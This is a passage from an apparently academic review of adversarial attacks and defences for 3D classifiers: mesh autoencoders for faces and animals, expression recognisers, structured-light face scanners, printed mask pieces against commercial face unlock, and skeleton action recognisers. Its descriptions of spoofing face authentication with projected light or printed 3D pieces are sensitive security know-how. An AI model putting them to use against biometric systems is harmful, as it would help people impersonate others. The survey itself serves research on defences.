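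On faces, the penalties seem to matter more than the band limit. An attack that moved every vertex freely under the same penalties distorted curvature less than the spectral attack (11.06 against 12.74) and matched the target better. On animals, the spectral attack distorted curvature less (7.78 against 9.46) but matched the target less closely. The spectral perturbations were strongest at the lowest frequencies, which carry most of the shape's form.

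### Results on faces and animals

Stolik and colleagues attacked 50 scans of each of 11 people, targeting each of the ten other people, which gives 5,500 pairs. For animals, they attacked 50 meshes of each of five species, targeting each of the other four, which gives 1,000 pairs. A separate PointNet classifier then labelled the reconstructions. For comparison, they adapted an attack on point-cloud autoencoders from *Geometric Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Clouds* (2020). That attack moves points freely and penalises the Chamfer distance.

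| Dataset and attack | Output labelled as target | Output not labelled as source | Curvature distortion of input | Detector accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMA, point-cloud attack | 96.22% | 98.05% | 40.17 | 98.56% |
| CoMA, SAGA | 99.31% | 99.82% | 12.74 | 53.69% |
| SMAL, point-cloud attack | 46.70% | 74.90% | 19.64 | 90.90% |
| SMAL, SAGA | 67.0% | 82.50% | 7.78 | 49.80% |

On animals, SAGA missed its target a third of the time. About half of those failures still produced a wrong species, often one closer to the source than the target was. One dog meant to become a hippopotamus came out as a horse, and another meant to become a cow came out as a leopard.

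These success rates measure only the outputs, but the attack must also leave the input looking like its source. As evidence that it does, Stolik and colleagues offer pictures, curvature figures and the detector, but no study with human viewers. They acknowledge that when the target face is too different from the source, the perturbation also changes the source's identity. Some of the attacks counted in the 99.31% may therefore have produced faces that no longer look like the original person.

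### Detecting the altered shapes

The detector is a small network that takes a mesh's raw coordinates and labels it clean or altered. For faces, Stolik and colleagues trained it on 5,000 pairs of clean and altered meshes from ten people, then tested it on 250 pairs from the eleventh. They repeated this with each person left out in turn and averaged the results. For animals, they trained it on 800 pairs from four species and tested it on 100 pairs from the fifth.

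Leaving out a whole class stops the detector from succeeding by memorising individual meshes. Each clean face appears in ten pairs, once for every target, so a random split would have put many clean faces in both the training and test sets.

Random guessing would score 50%, so the detector learned almost nothing useful about SAGA. It did learn to detect the point-cloud attack on people and species that were not in its training data, presumably because a rough surface looks much the same on any shape.

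However, the test is hard for the detector. A network trained without horses has to tell a slightly altered horse from a normal one using only coordinates. In a face recognition system, the enrolled users would be known, so developers could train a detector on them.

A simpler check would compare the autoencoder's input with its output. By the triangle inequality,

distance(input, output) ≥ distance(source, target) − distance(input, source) − distance(output, target).

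A successful attack makes the last two distances small, so the gap between input and output must be nearly as large as the difference between the two people or species. The autoencoder should reproduce a clean shape of a familiar class almost unchanged. The check would probably work better on animals than on faces, where the nearest target may differ little from the source. Stolik and colleagues don't report trying this check.

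### Transfer to other autoencoders

The attack normally needs the autoencoder's parameters. To test it without them, Stolik and colleagues fed the altered faces to two other autoencoders:

| Autoencoder | Output labelled as target | Output not labelled as source |
|---|---|---|
| The one attacked | 99.31% | 99.82% |
| Same design, trained from a different random start | 77.04% | 95.56% |
| Ranjan and colleagues' convolutional design | 33.67% | 87.02% |

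Random guessing among 11 people would hit the target 9.1% of the time, so even the convolutional autoencoder often rebuilt the intended person. The 87.02% is harder to interpret because some of the errors may come from the rebuilding itself. Stolik and colleagues don't say how often the classifier recognises clean faces after this autoencoder has rebuilt them. They didn't test transfer on animals.

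### Reconstruction as a filter

An autoencoder could also protect a classifier. Because it encodes each animal in only 30 numbers, it may discard a small unnatural deformation and return a shape close to the original.

Stolik and colleagues tested this with Rampini and colleagues' spectral attack, which they optimised directly on 250 animals. The attack changed PointNet's label for 86% of them. After the altered animals had passed through the autoencoder, PointNet mislabelled only 1.6%, compared with 0.8% of the clean animals, so the filter removed nearly all of the attack's effect. A second attack, designed for point clouds, caused the classifier to mislabel 58% of the animals, but it labelled 99% of the reconstructions correctly.

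Stolik and colleagues present these results as evidence that attacks on classifiers do not work on autoencoders. The results are also encouraging for defence, but neither attack took the autoencoder into account. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence, called an adaptive attack, would treat the autoencoder and classifier as a single network and calculate gradients through both.

SAGA comes close to such a test. The attack never used the classifier, yet 82.5% of its animals and 99.82% of its faces were misclassified after passing through the autoencoder. An attacker who did use the classifier would have an easier task, because causing a wrong label doesn't require making the autoencoder reconstruct a whole target shape. Running the filter repeatedly would help little, since 55.3% of the animals and 99.51% of the faces still had the target label after three passes.

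Despite these figures, the filter might still force an attacker to make larger, more visible changes, but nobody seems to have measured how much larger. It also has a drawback for honest users, because an autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar people less accurately. When Stolik and colleagues aimed the attack at a twelfth person, who was not in the training set, the output's curvature error rose from 9.59 to 16.30. A filter trained only on enrolled people might make a stranger's face look more like an enrolled person's.

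### Low-pass filtering

A simpler filter removes fine detail without learning what animals or faces look like. *LPF-Defense* (Naderi, Etemadi and colleagues, 2022) describes a point cloud by its distance from the centre in every direction and splits this function into spherical harmonics, which are the Laplace–Beltrami eigenfunctions of the sphere. It then weakens the high frequencies and rebuilds the cloud. The classifier trains on filtered shapes, alone or mixed with the originals, and the defence also filters test shapes.

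On ModelNet40, the mixed version raised PointNet's accuracy under six attacks from 0–60% to 69–87%, and its accuracy on clean shapes from 88.4% to 91.8%.

The defence assumes that attacks mostly change high frequencies. Naderi and colleagues support this by dividing the change in each coefficient by its original value. This exaggerates changes at high frequencies, where coefficients are usually small. A change of 0.01 is 1% of a coefficient of 1 but 50% of a coefficient of 0.02. None of their six attacks was restricted to smooth deformations.

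The filter also suits some deformable shapes better than others. It records only one distance per direction, which is adequate for most of a face. But a forearm held in front of the chest lies in the same direction as the chest behind it, so the filter cannot record both.

Stolik and colleagues trained their autoencoder on low-pass-filtered shapes and attacked it again with SAGA. They report that the attack remained highly effective because it changes the low frequencies, which the filter keeps. The explanation is convincing, but they support it with only one pictured example and give no success rate. They also describe filtering only the training shapes, whereas the original defence filters the inputs as well. Filtering the inputs would probably not remove a smooth perturbation, though it might weaken the finer parts of SAGA's.

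### Purification defences since 2022

Purification means cleaning an input before it reaches the classifier. No purification defence from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been tested on faces, animals or human bodies, with or without an adaptive attack. The published tests use ModelNet40, ScanObjectNN and ShapeNet, which all contain mainly rigid objects.

The most thorough adaptive test comes from an older paper, *PointDP* (Sun, Nie and colleagues, 2022). Its defense adds random noise to a point cloud and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic shapes in many small steps. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that the noise must be strong enough to remove the perturbation but weak enough to keep the object recognizable.

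Sun and colleagues attacked the combined system with gradients calculated through the denoising steps. Six classifiers kept 71 to 79% accuracy on a sample of 128 ModelNet40 shapes. The defence lowered accuracy on clean shapes by an average of 4.9 percentage points. Sun and colleagues also found that a white-box test can overstate robustness. An adversarially trained DGCNN kept 67.4% accuracy against projected gradient descent, a white-box attack, but only 5.4% against a black-box attack. They attribute the difference to the network's selection of nearest neighbours, which disrupts the gradients that a white-box attack needs.

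Sun and colleagues concede that their own defence also relies on making gradients hard to follow. This is a weak basis for a defence. *PurSAMERE* (2026), which is not specific to 3D data, cites tests in which randomised purifiers lost most of their accuracy under strong white-box attacks. It proposes a purifier without randomness.

Smooth perturbations may be especially difficult for diffusion to remove. The noise moves each point independently, so it easily hides a small displacement of one point. But if 100 neighbouring points all move outwards by half the noise's standard deviation, averaging over them reduces the noise's standard deviation to a tenth and leaves a shift five times that size. A good denoiser would probably treat the bulge as part of the body and keep it. Noise strong enough to hide the bulge might also hide the features that distinguish one person from another.

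*PWAVEP* needs no training. It ranks points by how strongly their fine detail affects the classifier and how unevenly they are spaced, deletes the top 1%, and suppresses fine detail in the next 9%. It does not alter low frequencies because high-frequency perturbations change standard distances between point clouds less than low-frequency ones of the same energy. Attackers therefore have good reason to use high frequencies when those distances matter, but attacks such as Mariani and colleagues' accept larger displacements to keep the surface smooth.

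In seven of eight combinations of classifier and dataset, the defence was least accurate against HiT-ADV, which hides deformations in intricate regions. The same tests included a re-implementation of Ada3Diff, a diffusion defence that estimates how distorted the input is and chooses how much noise to add accordingly. Ada3Diff's accuracy on ModelNet40 ranged from 51 to 89%, depending on the classifier and attack. The attacker did not take either defence into account.

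Jung and colleagues train a small network to predict a correction for every point, using pairs of clean and attacked shapes. PointNet's average accuracy under 11 attacks rose from 6.0% to 84.7%, and cleaning a shape took 0.002 seconds. The attacks again targeted only the classifier. When the training pairs came from a single type of attack, average accuracy on ModelNet40 was 86.2% against that type and 74.8% against the others. The correction network could also be trained on smooth perturbations of faces or animals, but nobody seems to have tried this.

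## 3D faces: points moved along the surface and errors induced in the scanner

The smooth attacks on CoMA faces and the later attacks on autoencoders change the shape of the face. *ε-Mesh Attack* (Cengiz, Gülşen and colleagues, 2024) instead attacks point-cloud networks that recognise facial expressions by moving points only along the original surface. Deforming the face could change its expression, but if every point stays on the surface, the original label is still correct.

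### Keeping each point in its triangle

The attack starts by placing one point at the barycentre of each triangle in a mesh (the average of the triangle's three corners). It then moves the points using the gradient, as projected gradient descent does, but corrects each step twice to keep every point inside its own triangle.

The first correction removes the part of the step that would lift the point off the surface. If g is the step and n is a vector perpendicular to the triangle, the corrected step is

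g′ = g − ((g·n)/(n·n)) n.

The second correction brings back any point that has crossed an edge. Cengiz and colleagues tried two rules. The central rule moves the point straight towards the barycentre until it meets the edge. The perpendicular rule moves it to the nearest point of the triangle, which may be on an edge or at a corner.

Consider a triangle with corners A = (0, 0, 0), B = (6, 0, 0) and C = (0, 6, 0). Its barycentre is (2, 2, 0), and its normal n is (0, 0, 1). Suppose the gradient gives a step of (4, 1, 5). The first correction removes the 5 and leaves (4, 1, 0), which moves the point from the barycentre to (6, 3, 0). This is outside the triangle, beyond the edge BC, which lies on the line x + y = 6. The central rule returns the point to (3.6, 2.4, 0), and the perpendicular rule to (4.5, 1.5, 0).

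After a second step in the same direction, the central rule returns the point to (3.6, 2.4, 0), so it makes no progress, while the perpendicular rule slides it along the edge to corner B. If the gradient stays constant, the move to B raises the loss about twice as much as the move to (3.6, 2.4, 0), which helps explain why the perpendicular version fools networks more often.

The parameter ε scales the permitted triangle about its barycentre. At ε = 1 the point can move anywhere in the whole triangle, and at ε = 0.5 the corner nearest B is (4, 1, 0).

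### Results on three sets of expressions

Cengiz and colleagues attacked DGCNN and PointNet with full access to their parameters. They trained and tested the networks on different people. The CoMA test set has two people making 12 expressions, the Bosphorus set has 14 people showing six emotions, and the FaceWarehouse set has 24 people in 20 facial poses. After the researchers removed the backs of the CoMA and FaceWarehouse heads, each face had about 4,000 points in CoMA and 12,000 in the other two datasets. The table gives accuracy after 250 steps at ε = 1.

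| Dataset and network | No attack | Central rule | Perpendicular rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoMA, DGCNN | 79.17% | 5.83% | 0.83% |
| CoMA, PointNet | 71.67% | 0.83% | 0.0% |
| Bosphorus, DGCNN | 69.04% | 3.57% | 0.0% |
| Bosphorus, PointNet | 60.71% | 19.04% | 7.14% |
| FaceWarehouse, DGCNN | 98.96% | 0.21% | 0.0% |
| FaceWarehouse, PointNet | 88.96% | 14.38% | 1.67% |

Ordinary projected gradient descent, which can move points off the surface, reduced accuracy to zero in every case and needed about five steps. The ε-mesh attack needed many more steps but took only 1.4 seconds for a CoMA face with PointNet and 5.9 seconds with DGCNN.

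According to the paper's abstract, the perpendicular attack confuses DGCNN 99.72% of the time and PointNet 97.06%. These figures are 100% minus the average accuracy under attack, so they include faces that the networks mislabelled even without the attack. PointNet mislabelled 39% of the unaltered Bosphorus faces.

The CoMA result also rests on little data. DGCNN classified 95 of the 120 test meshes correctly before the attack and one after it, but the meshes come from only 24 recordings, with five neighbouring frames from each. FaceWarehouse provides better evidence because it has 480 test faces and the classifier was 98.96% accurate on them before the attack. The attack reduced that accuracy to zero.

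Bosphorus has no meshes, so Cengiz and colleagues estimated a surface from the scanned points. The attack keeps points on this estimated surface, which may differ slightly from the real face. Cengiz and colleagues suggest that errors in the estimate explain why PointNet kept 7.14% accuracy. This is possible, but PointNet was also more robust than DGCNN on FaceWarehouse, which needed no such estimate.

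### Sampling as a weakness separate from shape

These results show that a network can recognise an expression from one set of points and fail to recognise it from another set on the same surface. The points don't have to move far. If half a head has an area of 750 cm² and 4,000 equal triangles cover it, the centre of each triangle is about 4 mm from its corners. Cengiz and colleagues report that the perpendicular attack performs well even at ε = 0.1, which would limit the movement to about 0.4 mm.

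Such small movements can matter because there are so many. Each point can move in two directions within its triangle, so the attacker controls about 8,000 numbers on a CoMA face, compared with 120 in Mariani and colleagues' smooth attack. Each movement may change the loss very little, but the attacker uses the gradient to choose movements whose effects add up.

The training data may have made the networks more fragile. Every training cloud consisted of the barycentres of the mesh triangles, and CoMA meshes all have the same triangles, so the points always lay at the same places on the face. The networks were never trained to give other samples of the surface the same label. Training on a random point from each triangle might make them more robust. Cengiz and colleagues don't report the networks' accuracy on random points, which would show whether any new sample causes errors or only a carefully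 chosen one.

The basic idea is older than their attack, which they believe is the first to use the mesh alongside the point cloud. Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, also projected points onto the triangles they came from and clipped them at the edges. On ModelNet40, this earlier attack succeeded 26.0% of the time against PointNet and 24.5% of the time against its successor, PointNet++. It succeeded less than 5% of the time on 16 classes chosen for their distinct shapes, such as cars and guitars.

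The gap between 26% and nearly 100% doesn't prove that faces are more vulnerable than objects, because Liu, Yu and Su used ten steps and 1,024 points, whereas Cengiz and colleagues used 250 steps and several thousand points. But the weak result on distinct classes suggests that similarity between classes matters. CoMA's expressions include "mouth middle" and "mouth extreme", which differ much less than a car and a guitar.

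Naderi and Bajić call attacks of this kind on-surface attacks. They also include attacks that delete points, because the remaining points are still on the surface.

### Drawing new points as a defence

In *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds*, which deals with rigid objects, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019) pointed out that moving points can deform the surface, resample it, or do both. If an attack only resamples the surface, they argued, a defender can easily undo it by drawing a new sample. They therefore designed an attack that moves points perpendicular to the surface and keeps them evenly spaced, so that some of its effect would survive resampling.

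No one appears to have tested resampling against the ε-mesh attack. Cengiz and colleagues suggest adversarial training and cleaning the input as countermeasures but do not test either.

If the defender has the original mesh, taking the barycentre of each triangle again recovers the original input exactly. Even an attacker who expects this defence cannot get round it by moving points within triangles, because the new points do not depend on the old ones. The attacker would have to change the shape itself, for instance with a smooth deformation, which resampling does not remove.

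A system that receives only the point cloud must first reconstruct the surface. Zhang and colleagues report that the success rate of earlier attacks on objects fell from 100% to under 10% in most cases when researchers built a mesh from the altered points and resampled it. This drop is encouraging, but those attacks pushed points off the surface, and the reconstructed meshes were very rough. The ε-mesh attack keeps points on the surface but spaces them less evenly, so a reconstruction might have small errors where the points are sparse.

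Reconstruction can also remove real features. In an example from *IF-Defense* (2020), the rebuilt mesh of a chair lacked legs, and PointNet classified it as a monitor. The paper's preferred method avoids this by adjusting the points directly instead of building a mesh. Reconstructing a face might lose detail in the lips and eyelids, which are small and convey much of the expression, though no part of a face is as thin as a chair leg.

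Attacks that move points along the surface leave fewer stray points for defences to detect. The usual defence of this kind, statistical outlier removal, deletes points that are unusually far from their neighbours. Liu, Yu and Su found that it reduced PointNet's error rate from 74.2% to 16.2% against an ordinary iterative attack on the 16 distinct classes. Against their on-surface attack, the error rate fell only from 4.3% to 2.5%, about the same as the 2.6% that the defence caused on clean shapes. Adversarial training raised the error rate on that attack from 4.3% to 6.8%, probably because the training examples came from a different type of attack. In an example from *Geometric Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Clouds*, removing off-surface points from an adversarial cloud made no difference because the harmful points lay on the surface.

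An attacker using the ε-mesh attack must edit the coordinates after the scan and before classification. A person standing in front of a scanner can't choose which points on their cheek it measures, but they can interfere with the measurement.

### Errors induced in the scanner

A structured-light scanner projects stripes onto a face and photographs them from a different angle. The stripes appear shifted where the face is nearer or further away. The software identifies which stripe position each camera pixel recorded and calculates the depth from the angle between the projector and the camera. Because the scanner infers shape from brightness, other light on the face can corrupt the measured shape.

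In *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) used projected light to deceive classifiers that identify people from the measured geometry of their faces. The light leaves the face unchanged but gives some points in the scan the wrong depth. The researchers studied attackers who control the scanner's own pattern and attackers who add light from a second projector. Unlike a 3D-printed object, the light can produce points well away from any real surface.

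In both situations the attacker needs to know the classifier and how the scanner calculates depth. Li and colleagues include the depth calculation in the attack so that they can trace how a change in the light affects the predicted identity. They penalise changes near the centre of the face and in flat areas, where they expect people to notice them most.

They trained the classifiers on scans from three public datasets, with 105, 52 and over 400 people, and on scans of ten more people they scanned themselves. The targets were PointNet, two versions of PointNet++, DGCNN, the newer point-cloud network CurveNet, and a network that uses depth images.

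| Test | Any wrong identity | A chosen identity |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scans, average over the point-cloud networks | 95% | 47% |
| Real scans of ten people | 90% | 40% |

In simulation, the attack by Li and colleagues succeeded at impersonating a randomly chosen person at rates ranging from 26% against one version of PointNet++ to 62% against PointNet. Three of the four older attacks they tested did better against both versions of PointNet++. The main advantage of their attack was the accuracy of the resulting shape. Its targeted version had less than half the average reconstruction error of a plain Carlini–Wagner attack (0.035 versus 0.079), with a similar success rate (47% versus 44%).

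The real-world results are close to the simulated ones, but ten people are too few for a precise estimate. If each person counts as one trial, four successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 12% to 74%. The scanner was a laboratory set-up with an industrial camera and home projectors, about 1.5 m from the face. Li and colleagues note that some phones use structured light for face authentication and suggest that the attack could extend to infrared scanners, but they did not attack a commercial product.

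Unlocking a phone also differs from the experiment, where the classifiers had to choose one identity from a fixed list, so any sufficiently large error produced a wrong name. The phone compares the face with its owner's and rejects it if the similarity is below a threshold. An attacker therefore has to impersonate the owner, which is closer to the targeted test.

### Skin and head movement

The attack is harder on a real face than on a stored scan because skin is translucent and reflects different amounts of light in different places. A projected pattern therefore looks different on a face than on white card. Li and colleagues simulate the reflected light with a Lambertian model, in which brightness depends on the skin's reflectance and its angle to the light. The model treats the surface as equally bright from all viewing directions and ignores light that enters the skin and emerges elsewhere.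 Li and colleagues do not report results by skin tone.

Head movement is the other limit, because a pattern calculated for one position falls on different parts of the face when the head turns. To allow for this, the attack averages its objective over small random rotations and shifts, which makes the altered scan slightly less accurate. It also repeats the classifier's usual resampling and rescaling during optimisation, and limits errors to the camera's line of sight. Together these measures raised the targeted success rate in simulation by 20 to 34 percentage points, depending on the network. Li and colleagues tested rotation by turning stored scans, and do not report a success rate for people moving their heads.

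An attacker without the classifier's parameters would do much worse. When Li and colleagues made untargeted attacks for one network and tried them on another, 17 to 54% succeeded, compared with 7 to 35% of plain Carlini–Wagner attacks.

Li and colleagues do not test a defence. Resampling would fail here because the new points would come from the same wrongly measured surface. Outlier removal might catch points far from the face, though the attack changes few points and the paper shows that most of the shape stays close to the original. A more direct check would be to scan the face twice with different stripe patterns and compare the results. A fixed pattern of added light should cause different errors in each scan, but this defence would need testing against an attacker who expected it.

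There is very little other evidence. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 papers published from 2016 to 2024. Only one used 3D face datasets, the same three that Li and colleagues used. *Face De-Identification* (2026) still uses Li and colleagues' work as its example of light that corrupts a 3D scan, and distinguishes it from attacks that relight a face to deceive image recognition.

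### Printed faces and projected images

A 3D object can fool a face recognition system without fooling a classifier of 3D shape. In *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) printed coloured pieces that cover part of an attacker's face and optimised them against networks that compare ordinary colour images. The pieces are shaped in 3D so that they fit the face and pass checks designed to detect flat photographs.

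The attack adjusts 224 coefficients of a statistical face model, which describe identity, expression and colour. Like the smooth attacks on meshes, it therefore avoids moving thousands of vertices freely. This restriction keeps the result face-like and helps it transfer to networks that the attacker can't inspect. In a digital test against one commercial recognition service, pieces covering the eyes and nose succeeded 87% of the time when made with the face model and 75% when made by moving vertices freely.

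Yang and colleagues then tested 50 pairs of an attacker and a victim with printed pieces:

| System | Result |
|---|---|
| Three commercial recognition services | Average similarity to the victim rose from 8.5–24.1% to 74.9–84.2% |
| Four commercial anti-spoofing services | 41 to 48 of 50 attackers passed |
| Two phones and two access-control systems | 23 of 50, 6 of 10, 7 of 10 and 3 of 10 attackers passed |

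The phones and access systems used several sensors, and an attempt succeeded only if the device accepted the face as both real and the victim's. Of 80 attempts, 39 succeeded. Yang and colleagues do not identify the devices, so we cannot tell whether any of them recognised people by measured geometry. Passing a depth check is not evidence that they did, because a check designed to reject flat pictures should accept a piece with real relief, whether or not its shape resembles the victim's.

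It is also unclear how much the shape contributes to the deception. Optimising only the shape had a success rate of 84.25% against the same commercial service, compared with 77.5% for optimising only the colour. But the pieces already had the victim's colouring before optimisation began, so the 84.25% doesn't measure the effect of shape alone. Some of the success may come from ordinary disguise, meaning a resemblance to the victim that a person would also notice.

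Projected-light attacks since then have mostly targeted colour images. In *ProjAttacker*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) project a pattern of facial features onto the attacker and simulate how skin reflects it and how a camera processes the picture. They argue that because masks cover the skin, they often fail liveness detection, which checks for a real, living face. Yang and colleagues found that partial coverings can often pass such checks, so whether a mask fails must depend on the system.

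The *Supplementary Material for ProjAttacker* describes 50 physical tests, which the researchers cite as evidence that aligning the projector was not a serious problem. The simulation uses a reflectance curve for Asian skin only. After learning about physical attacks, thirty people compared ProjAttacker with two other methods and chose the best for stealth, practicality and appearance, so we can't tell from their answers whether an unprepared observer would notice the light.

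Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System*, also attack image recognition. These attacks change the colour of a face, not its shape. Visible light should have little effect on an infrared depth scanner, although it might disturb a scanner that uses visible stripes.

### Masks and liveness detection

In *UiAs*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested phones and tablets from four manufacturers with high-quality full masks that accurately copied a person's face. The masks unlocked the devices in 37 to 83% of attempts, depending on the manufacturer, with an average of 64%. Flat attacks, such as photographs, failed on all the devices.

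People could also mistake such a mask for the victim, so it is not an adversarial example, and a more robust classifier would not help. The system needs liveness detection to reject the mask. Depth sensors alone can't provide this when the mask has the right depth, and a worn mask absorbs body heat, which weakens thermal checks.

Chen, Lyu and colleagues instead send radio waves and sound at the face, because skin and mask materials reflect them differently. But the echoes depend more on the face's shape than on its material. In a preliminary test with three people, detectors using radio, sound or both were 93 to 98% accurate on the people they had trained on but only 57 to 62% accurate on others, where guessing would score 50%. Their detector compares the two signals and subtracts what they have in common, which is mainly the shape. This raised accuracy on unseen people to 93.25%.

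That is a large improvement, but about one decision in 15 is still wrong. How serious this is depends on whether the errors reject real users or accept masks. Better training data is expensive to collect because each person needs a custom mask that costs about $2,000.

Skin detection would not stop Li and colleagues' attack on the scanner, because the attacker shows a real, living face, which the detector would correctly accept. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) argues that systems need defences against several categories of attack, because operators may not know in advance which one they face. It also warns that depth sensors remain vulnerable to more advanced deception. A 3D face scanner therefore needs to check both that the face is living skin and that the measured shape matches the real one. Chen, Lyu and colleagues' detector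 addresses the first, but no one seems to have tested a defence for the second against adversarial light.

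## Human bodies in motion: classifiers of skeleton sequences

Systems that recognise actions such as kicking, drinking or falling have to follow a body over time. Many ignore the body's surface and work from a skeleton, the 3D positions of about 25 joints in each frame. Depth cameras and motion-capture systems supply these positions, which depend less on lighting and viewing angle than video does.

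Most recent skeleton classifiers treat a motion as a graph in which each joint in each frame is a node and bones link the joints within a frame. ST-GCN, the first graph network for this task, also links each joint to itself in the next frame. Each layer combines a joint's features with those of its linked nodes, so after several layers the features of a wrist also reflect the elbow, the shoulder and the wrist's earlier positions. The later MS-G3D takes bones as well as joints as input, and SGN also receives the type of each joint, such as "left wrist".

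A 60-frame clip of 25 joints, each with three coordinates, contains 4,500 numbers, less than a third as many as a single CoMA face. *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2021) argues that this leaves an attacker little room to make unnoticed changes, because people easily notice a small displacement of one joint.

### Bone length and acceleration

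Bones don't stretch, so distances measured along the skeleton stay the same when a person moves, while the straight-line distance from hand to hip changes. Constant bone length therefore distinguishes movements a body can make from distortions it can't, as near-isometry does for surfaces.

Suppose an attacker moves the wrist at the end of a 25 cm forearm. Rotating the forearm about the elbow by 2° moves the wrist 2 × 25 × sin 1° ≈ 0.87 cm and doesn't change the bone's length. Moving the wrist the same distance along the bone makes the forearm 3.5% longer or shorter. Both changes have the same L2 norm.

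Constant bone length doesn't guarantee a plausible pose, since an elbow that bends backwards also has bones of the right length. Attackers who want plausible poses also need to limit joint angles, and they have to consider timing. If the forearm is 2° out of place throughout a clip, the wrist's acceleration hardly changes. If it is out of place for a single frame at 30 frames a second, a viewer would see a twitch, because the wrist jumps 0.87 cm and back, which adds an acceleration of about 16 m/s², more than one and a half times that of gravity.

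Early attacks already accounted for such constraints. *Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (2019) introduced CIASA, the first attack on graph networks for skeletons, which is designed to keep the motion coherent and the anatomy plausible. *Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (2020) expressed these constraints as equations and added an early defence.

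### SMART: penalties for changes in bones and dynamics

Wang, He and colleagues' attack, SMART, is a white-box attack. It minimises

0.4 · C + 0.6 · (0.3 · D + 0.7 · B).

In the untargeted version, C falls as the network becomes less confident in the true label. B is the average squared change in bone lengths, frame by frame. D measures changes in the dynamics:

D = 0.6 ‖q − q̂‖² + 0.4 ‖q″ − q̂″‖²,

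where q contains the original joint positions, q̂ the altered ones, and the double prime stands for acceleration. B and D are penalties, so SMART can still change bone lengths a little if this helps to fool the network. It compares each frame with the same frame of the original because tracking errors make measured bone lengths vary over time.

Wang, He and colleagues attacked five networks on three datasets. HDM05 contains clean motion capture of five performers, MHAD has 12 people performing 11 actions, and NTU60 has more than 56,000 depth-camera recordings of 40 people performing 60 actions. Averaged over the networks, untargeted attacks succeeded 98.8% of the time on HDM05, 96.7% on MHAD and 97.9% on NTU60. With randomly chosen target labels, the averages were 80.2%, 71.6% and 89.7%.

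The researchers also showed HDM05 and MHAD motions to 41 people. Viewers chose the original label over the network's new label 93.3% of the time. When the original and altered motions played side by side, viewers saw no difference in 81.9% of cases. That figure may be too high, because the check for careless viewers discarded people who too often reported a difference between two identical motions, and someone who answered "same" every time would have passed. In a separate comparison on HDM05, viewers missed 90% of the changes made to fool ST-GCN but only 42% of those made to fool an older recurrent network.

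Another test compared SMART with simpler penalties. Viewers found SMART's motions the most natural, followed by those made with a penalty on displacement and acceleration, then displacement alone, then displacement and bone length. Adding a bone-length penalty without an acceleration penalty therefore did not help. SMART generally moved the joints further than the displacement-only attack did, even where viewers preferred SMART, so large coordinated movements can evidently look more natural than small uncoordinated ones.

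SMART can also attack a network with motions made to fool a substitute network, but the results are erratic. On NTU60, motions made to fool 2s-AGCN also fooled three other networks about 98% of the time, but fooled MS-G3D only 3% of the time.

### BASAR: a search that needs only the label

Diao, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *BASAR*, assume that the attacker sees only the classifier's final label. Their attack starts from a motion that the classifier already assigns to a wrong class and gradually brings it closer to the motion under attack. Each round has three steps:

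1. Take a small random step that keeps the label wrong and the distance to the original roughly the same.
2. Move straight towards the original, stopping before the label becomes correct.
3. Convert the joint positions to angles, find a similar motion that respects the joint limits and has similar angular acceleration, and convert it back to positions.

Converting to angles in the third step automatically preserves bone lengths. If the classifier labels the sequence correctly again after this step, the attack blends the result with the previous version until the classifier mislabels it.

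BASAR succeeded in 100% of untargeted and targeted attacks on ST-GCN, MS-G3D and SGN, using HDM05, NTU60 and Kinetics-400, a set of noisy skeletons from online videos. This success rate was almost guaranteed because the search starts with a wrong label and accepts only wrong labels. How close the final motion is to the original and how natural it looks are more useful measures of the attack.

The search also needs many queries. *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a longer paper on the attack, reports averages from 180 to 23,227 queries per motion, depending on the network, dataset and type of attack. An operator could limit the number of queries, which might force an attacker to stop early with a more visible change.

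### Adversarial motions among natural ones

Diao, Shao and colleagues describe adversarial skeleton motions as "rather common" on the data manifold, the set of inputs that could occur naturally. They dispute researchers' frequent assumption that adversarial examples lie off this manifold. They count a motion as natural if every frame has the correct bone lengths and keeps all joint angles within human limits. The table gives the share of BASAR's motions that passed this test.

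| Dataset and attack | ST-GCN | MS-G3D | SGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDM05, untargeted | 99.55% | 0.13% | 60.52% |
| HDM05, targeted | 56.98% | 1.64% | 20.96% |
| NTU60, untargeted | 4.68% | 0.86% | 28.95% |
| NTU60, targeted | 0.63% | 0.00% | 2.63% |

Such motions exist, but how common they are depends heavily on the network and the data. The 2022 paper adds two newer networks, FR-HEAD and CTR-GCN. On HDM05, 93.2% of the untargeted motions for FR-HEAD and 45.0% of those for CTR-GCN passed, but on NTU60 only 10.8% and 2.2% did. The blending after the third step may explain some of the failures, because a straight-line blend of two poses shortens bones. For example, if the forearm directions in the two poses are 60° apart, the forearm in the halfway blend is 13% too short.

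The test also uses a narrow definition of "natural". It checks each pose separately, so a trembling motion could pass, even though the attack tries to prevent trembling. It does not check whether a person could keep their balance or produce the forces the motion requires.

A study with 50 viewers gives some support for the broader claim. Using HDM05, Diao, Shao and colleagues found that viewers saw no difference from the original in 94.6% of the "on-manifold" motions, compared with 84.7% of the others. Viewers also usually found motions more natural when they were made with the third step. However, that comparison included motions for MS-G3D, almost none of which pass the strict test even with the third step, so it is better evidence that the projection helps than that the results lie exactly on the manifold.

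Viewers chose the original label for 88% of the motions that fooled ST-GCN, 83% for MS-G3D and 67% for SGN. For SGN, a third of the answers matched the network's new label, so the 100% success rate probably includes some motions whose action had really changed, which are not adversarial examples even if they look natural.

### What this means for rejecting unnatural inputs

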